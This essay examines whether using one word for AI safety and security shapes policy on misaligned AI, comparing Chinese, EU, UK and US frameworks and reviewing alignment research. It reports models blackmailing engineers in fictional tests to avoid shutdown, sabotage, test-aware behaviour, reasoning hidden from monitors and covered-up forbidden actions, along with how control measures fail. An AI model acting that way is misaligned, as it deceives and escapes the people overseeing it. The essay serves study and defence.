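Using one word for safety and security probably does little by itself to turn concern about misaligned AI into measures against human enemies. China's main AI framework uses the shared word *anquan* but mostly recommends limits on what a system may do. The EU's code of practice, whose drafters used both English words, has more measures designed to withstand an opponent. The expertise of a document's drafters, the politics around them and the difficulty of measuring a model's aims explain more of the pattern. Word choice still has some effect, mainly on who takes part and what they think they may discuss.

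### From a word to a measure

Anyone who blames the word has to defend a chain of four steps:

1. A government or company chooses a word such as "security" for a new body or document.
2. Officials read the word as a limit on the body's remit.
3. The remit affects whom the body hires and what its staff count. A security institute might hire experts in breaking into computers and count successful jailbreaks.
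4. The staff choose measures that they know how to use and whose success they can count.

A misaligned model might then end up behind better locks without anyone having considered whether different training would help more.

In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Fearnley and Habli of the University of York argue that a field's boundaries affect which risks people prioritise, where funding goes, whose expertise counts and what regulation governments pursue. Their argument supports the middle of this chain and is plausible, but they do not test it by comparing institutions that use different words. They also describe the widening of "safety" as partly "a tool in ongoing struggles over resources". If so, people who already want a certain kind of work may choose the word that suits it, rather than the word shaping the work.

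Three other explanations could produce the same documents without any help from the word:

- **Expertise.** People recommend the methods they know. Cybersecurity agencies should therefore favour containment and attack testing in any language, and alignment researchers should write about alignment even under a "security" heading.
- **Political hostility.** Some politicians associate "safety" with censorship and regulation. Names should then change when the political mood does, and the most contested subjects, such as bias, should disappear first. Technical work could carry on under another name.
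- **Ease of measurement.** It is easier to count thefts and jailbreaks than to measure what a model aims at. Rules on attacks should then be firmer than rules on misalignment whoever writes them, and human threats that are hard to measure should also get weak rules.

If the choice of word determined policy, Chinese documents would focus more on adversaries than European ones do, and Britain's institute would have turned away from alignment once it became a "security" institute.

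### What the documents show

The table covers the main documents discussed so far and adds Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour the company wants its model to have. Anthropic uses it in training, so it is both a policy document and part of an alignment measure. The last column lists the kinds of measure that could reduce harm from a misaligned model.

| Document | Word in the title or the issuer's name | Issuer | Covers misalignment? | Kinds of measure for it |
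|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's AI governance framework, 2024 and 2025 editions | *Anquan* | TC260, a cybersecurity committee | Yes, as loss of control | Restriction, alignment |
| China's standard for generative AI services | *Anquan* | Standards authorities, with TC260 | No | None |
| UK research agenda | Security | AI Security Institute | Yes | Adversary-focused, alignment |
| US request for advice on agents | Security | CAISI | Yes | None specified |
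| US executive order on advanced AI | Security | The president | No | None |
| US guide to AI incidents | Security | NIST, NSA and CISA | Yes, as uninstructed actions | Restriction, adversary-focused, reliability |
| AI Risk Management Framework | Neither | NIST | Only as unexpected behaviour | Restriction |
| EU code of practice | Safety and security | Independent experts, for the Commission | Yes | All four, but alignment training only as an example |
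| Preparedness Framework | Neither | OpenAI | Yes, without thresholds of its own | Restriction, alignment |
| Frontier Safety Framework | Safety | Google DeepMind | Yes | Adversary-focused |
| Risk report of August 2026 | Neither | Anthropic | Yes | Alignment, restriction, adversary-focused |
| Claude's Constitution | Neither | Anthropic | Yes, as behaviour that departs from the company's intentions | Alignment |

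The prediction about China and Europe fails. TC260's 2024 and 2025 editions had six measures relevant to loss of control: four restrictions and two alignment measures. Three of the ten main measures in the EU code focus on adversaries. The comparison is rough because the code is much more detailed, and the gap may have narrowed, since TC260's 2026 edition also discusses sandboxing and real-time monitoring. Even so, nothing here suggests that having a single word made the Chinese drafters focus mainly on adversaries.

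The British case is also evidence against the word as the explanation, since the AI Security Institute funds alignment research. In China, TC260's framework covers loss of control, but the standard the committee worked on does not. Both documents use the term *anquan* and involved the same committee, so neither the word nor the committee's expertise can explain the difference.

Contributors' expertise explains other documents better. Security agencies helped write the US incident guide, which has no heading on training a model, while the EU code, with an AI safety researcher among its chairs, made loss of control a compulsory risk. TC260 fits less well, because if expertise were the explanation, a cybersecurity committee should have produced more measures aimed at adversaries. But TC260 also worked with AI laboratories and universities, so its name is a poor guide to who contributed. This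 makes the explanation hard to test, since almost any result would fit some contributor's expertise.

Politics best explains the new names, and why Britain dropped bias and free speech as research topics but kept alignment. But hostility to the English word "safety" cannot explain why European drafters were vaguer about alignment training than about encryption.

The hostility may come partly from language. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), an essay published on the day of the British announcement, suggests that some people had come to associate "AI safety" with emotional harm, a highly partisan subject in America. JD Vance, the US vice-president, dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" and called for building things such as reliable power plants. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West of the AI Now Institute reply that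 safety engineering is what makes power plants reliable, and they blame the AI industry for separating the word from that history. If they are right, careless use of "safety" helped to make the word unpopular, and its unpopularity then affected the remits of public bodies. This effect of language would be different from confusing accidents with attacks.

### Can anyone measure alignment?

The measurement explanation fits more of the documents than the other explanations do. It fits both the EU code's vagueness about alignment training and OpenAI's lack of thresholds for two human threats, nuclear weapons and mass manipulation.

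But researchers can now measure some kinds of misalignment. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) studied ten kinds of failure that already have public benchmarks, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They had AI agents search the literature, propose training methods and try them on another model. For comparison, 28 experienced human researchers had up to eight hours to develop methods for the same benchmarks. The agents' best methods beat the human researchers' methods, and also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not trained for and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

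Benchmarks for deception already exist, but of the four company and laboratory frameworks compared earlier, only the one from Shanghai sets limits on it. The other developers may hesitate because a low score shows only that a model does well on the benchmark. *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (Anthropic, 2026), a summary of the same research, likewise states that benchmarks can quantify common failures but that measuring the success of alignment research is "enormously challenging".

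An AI model can behave better when it recognises a test. A company that hires people to break into its offices doesn't have this problem, because locks work the same way whether or not they are being tested. In 2025, Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 unexpectedly showed a 0% rate of misaligned behaviour on the company's existing alignment tests. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action in order to pass. When researchers partly suppressed the pattern of internal activity associated with being tested, the rate rose to about 8%.

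The word therefore plays a small role in these documents. It seems to matter most early on, when people decide whether a subject concerns them. For example, CAISI's request for advice on agent security attracted many sellers of security products, but its title did not prevent respondents from recommending better training.

### Critics of how AI companies use the words

Some critics think that the confusion is at its worst among people who have two words and use them badly. Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, argues that what AI companies call safety is really security. The Georgia Institute of Technology researcher contrasts the two in three ways:

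- **Who sets the standard.** Society decides how much risk is tolerable in safety, while the owner of a system writes its security policy.
- **What the standard covers.** Safety is a property of a whole system, including its users. Security often protects a boundary around one component.
- **When the work is finished.** A safety engineer can stop when the remaining risk is tolerable, at least until conditions change. Against an opponent who adapts, there is no such resting point.

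Singhal illustrates this with guns. A gun in a locked safe is secure, but a society is safe from guns only if its laws, training and norms keep people from firing them at each other. Singhal compares company frameworks to the lock. The developer sets the thresholds, tests whether the model stays within them and decides whether its own safeguards are good enough. Singhal writes that this "makes the model secure, not the system safe".

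The point about who sets the standard is strong, since Anthropic let METR review its risk report but still decides which risks it will accept. Singhal's definition of security is too broad to settle much else, though. It covers the enforcement of any policy an owner writes, so training a model to be honest would count as security if the developer had decided what honesty meant. Sandboxing and honesty training would then belong in the same category, although they work in entirely different ways. Singhal says the argument concerns definitions and leaves open whether the measures work.

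Singhal also objects to saying that a model has "gone rogue", because this hides the people who chose its training data, ranked its answers, wrote its principles and set its limits. Incident reports should therefore record who made the decisions as well as what the model did. Investigators need both, because the human mistake behind Anthropic's test break-ins does not explain why the model carried on.

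Khlaaf and West object to the way AI companies use technical terms. A safety case is supposed to show that a system meets a target set in advance. Google DeepMind wrote of setting a robustness target based on a safety case, which reverses the order. In cybersecurity, a red-team exercise tests whether an organisation can detect and respond to a staged attack, but AI companies often use the term for prompting a model until it produces something harmful. A regulator who knows the older meanings might think a company has done more than it has.

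Khlaaf and West want society to set numerical limits on risk before engineers try to meet them. They cite Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis, who proposed that nuclear power should cause no more than about one death a year for every 10,000 people. Companies' frameworks promise that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe" but give no comparable figure. The criticism is fair, although nobody has a failure rate for hidden misalignment to check against such a limit.

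Khlaaf and West are less convincing when they treat alignment as a distraction from safety. They argue that alignment concerns what a system is trying to do, while safety concerns the hazards it creates. Yet their own account of safety covers harm to a system's surroundings "including due to the system intent itself". An agent that breaks into a government website to finish its research fits that description. They wrote in April 2025, when it was easier to call such behaviour speculative.

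Fearnley and Habli describe a longer-term change in the meaning of "safety". Engineers traditionally used the word for harm to health, property and the environment. In AI, it has spread to new subjects, such as biased hiring and human extinction, and to milder harms, such as low mood after using a chatbot. They call this "concept creep", a term from psychology for how words such as "bullying" and "trauma" came to cover more cases.

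They do not judge whether the change is good overall. A broad meaning can lead developers to consider more kinds of harm and to specify which ones a safety case covers, but it also causes disputes. They quote the journalist Reed Albergotti, who compared the broad meaning to asking America's workplace safety agency to prevent discrimination and retain workers who had been laid off. Companies may also present general improvements in a model as progress on safety, a practice known as "safetywashing".

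Even the traditional definition of "safety" can cover misaligned AI, because a machine that killed people would plainly harm their health. The cause is the main thing that is new. But Fearnley and Habli count existential risk as one of the new subjects, which suggests that politicians who cut "safety" back to its old meaning might discard loss of control along with bias.

In an essay, the Center for AI Policy warned that Britain's renamed institute would consider only harms with a clear perpetrator and neglect malfunctions, which it compared to worrying about an aeroplane's pilot but not the safety of the aeroplane. The institute's research agenda proved this wrong three months later. The Center also argued that the name is not worth a fight as long as the institution covers both misuse and faults in the technology, and that argument has held up better. By that standard, CAISI's published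 evaluations of Chinese models fall short.

People who work in computer security sometimes have the opposite complaint, that people who talk about AI safety focus on future catastrophes and neglect ordinary weaknesses in products companies already use, such as prompt injection or malicious code in a model downloaded from a public library. The word "security" may not draw attention to these problems either, because in AI policy it often means stopping foreign spies from stealing a company's model weights.

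Khlaaf and West offer some support for this complaint from the defence sector. They cite the US Navy's chief information officer, who warned that commercial models have "inherent security vulnerabilities" and advised against their operational use. They also warn against ranking security threats above safety hazards, since each can cause the other. If safety and security engineers both feel neglected, it is hard to argue that merging the words has simply favoured one side.

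### Is it a mistake to treat a misaligned model as an opponent?

The case for using measures meant for adversaries against misalignment is that worst-case assumptions do not require anyone to trust the model. Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, distinguishes shaping an AI's motivations from limiting its options. An agent with no network connection cannot break into a hospital over the internet, whatever it is trying to do. AI control researchers design and test safeguards on the assumption that the model may try to defeat them. Such safeguards can also work when people are wrong about why a model misbehaves.

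These defences may weaken as models improve. The forum post *returning to arc* argues that even people optimistic about monitoring and control usually expect them to fail eventually, when humans can no longer recognise malicious behaviour even if somebody points it out. Nobody knows when that will happen. The post also argues that different methods are likely to fail together, in which case a second or third safeguard would help less than it appears to.

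Safeguards based only on what a model writes may become less useful just as the model becomes more dangerous. Lindsey (2026) gives a practical reason to worry about this in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Lindsey's team at Anthropic is therefore working on methods that inspect a model's internal activity directly.

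The other objection is that containment does not improve a model's aims. Removing a bad tendency requires finding out where it came from.

### What alignment training has achieved

Anthropic did this after earlier research found that AI models, including its own, sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this behavior mainly to a gap in the training of the Claude 4 models. Nearly all the safety training was chat, with no examples of a model using tools to act by itself. In an unfamiliar situation, the model probably fell back on patterns from the text it was first trained on, including science fiction about dangerous machines. It behaved worse when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

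The researchers tried several remedies on Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22% of runs on a set of tests involving blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime:

- They trained it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations. The rate fell only to 15%.
- They used examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons. The rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of examples brought it to about 1%.
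- They used conversations in which a human faced a dilemma and the AI gave advice. This worked as well as the larger set with about one twenty-eighth as much text.

The advice result is the most encouraging because the training data hardly resembled the tests. The AI was not under threat, used no tools and had nothing to gain. The resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of misaligned behaviour. In another experiment, the team trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, and its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that such documents can affect what a model learns later. Two models given identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on which description of their intended behaviour they had been trained on beforehand.

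Training directly on imitations of the test worked less well than the scores suggested. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was very good at recognising tests, in this way. Its blackmail rate was close to zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained this way. Kutasov and colleagues call the approach risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without greatly reducing it.

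They acknowledge that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its later training rewarded cheating. Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the blackmail tests, but they could not rule out situations in which it would choose to do something catastrophic. They also do not know whether the methods will work on much more capable models.

Events since then have justified the caution. Lindsey cites attacks by AI systems on real people and computers, and attempts to cover up forbidden actions, as reasons Anthropic needs better ways to investigate misalignment. The team also wants to predict how training will affect a model's alignment, which implies that it cannot yet do so reliably. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, written before the break-ins of 2026, Anthropic's Evan Hubinger (posting as evhub, 2025) judged most models at the time "pretty well aligned" but remained very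 worried about future ones.

Treating a model as an opponent therefore makes sense when deciding what it may access and when designing tests that it might try to cheat on, but it is a poor way to find out why the model misbehaves. A security team that saw Claude 4 purely as an enemy might have removed its email access. That would have prevented the blackmail but left the gap in its training, which could have caused different problems in the next product.

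Better training doesn't justify relaxing the limits either, because a developer cannot yet tell from a good score whether the training has worked. Anthropic had kept other tests out of the training, and without them it would not have discovered that its direct approach had failed to carry over. A guide that calls for sandboxes and shutdown switches, but doesn't cover how the model was trained, gives a company no reason to hold any tests back.
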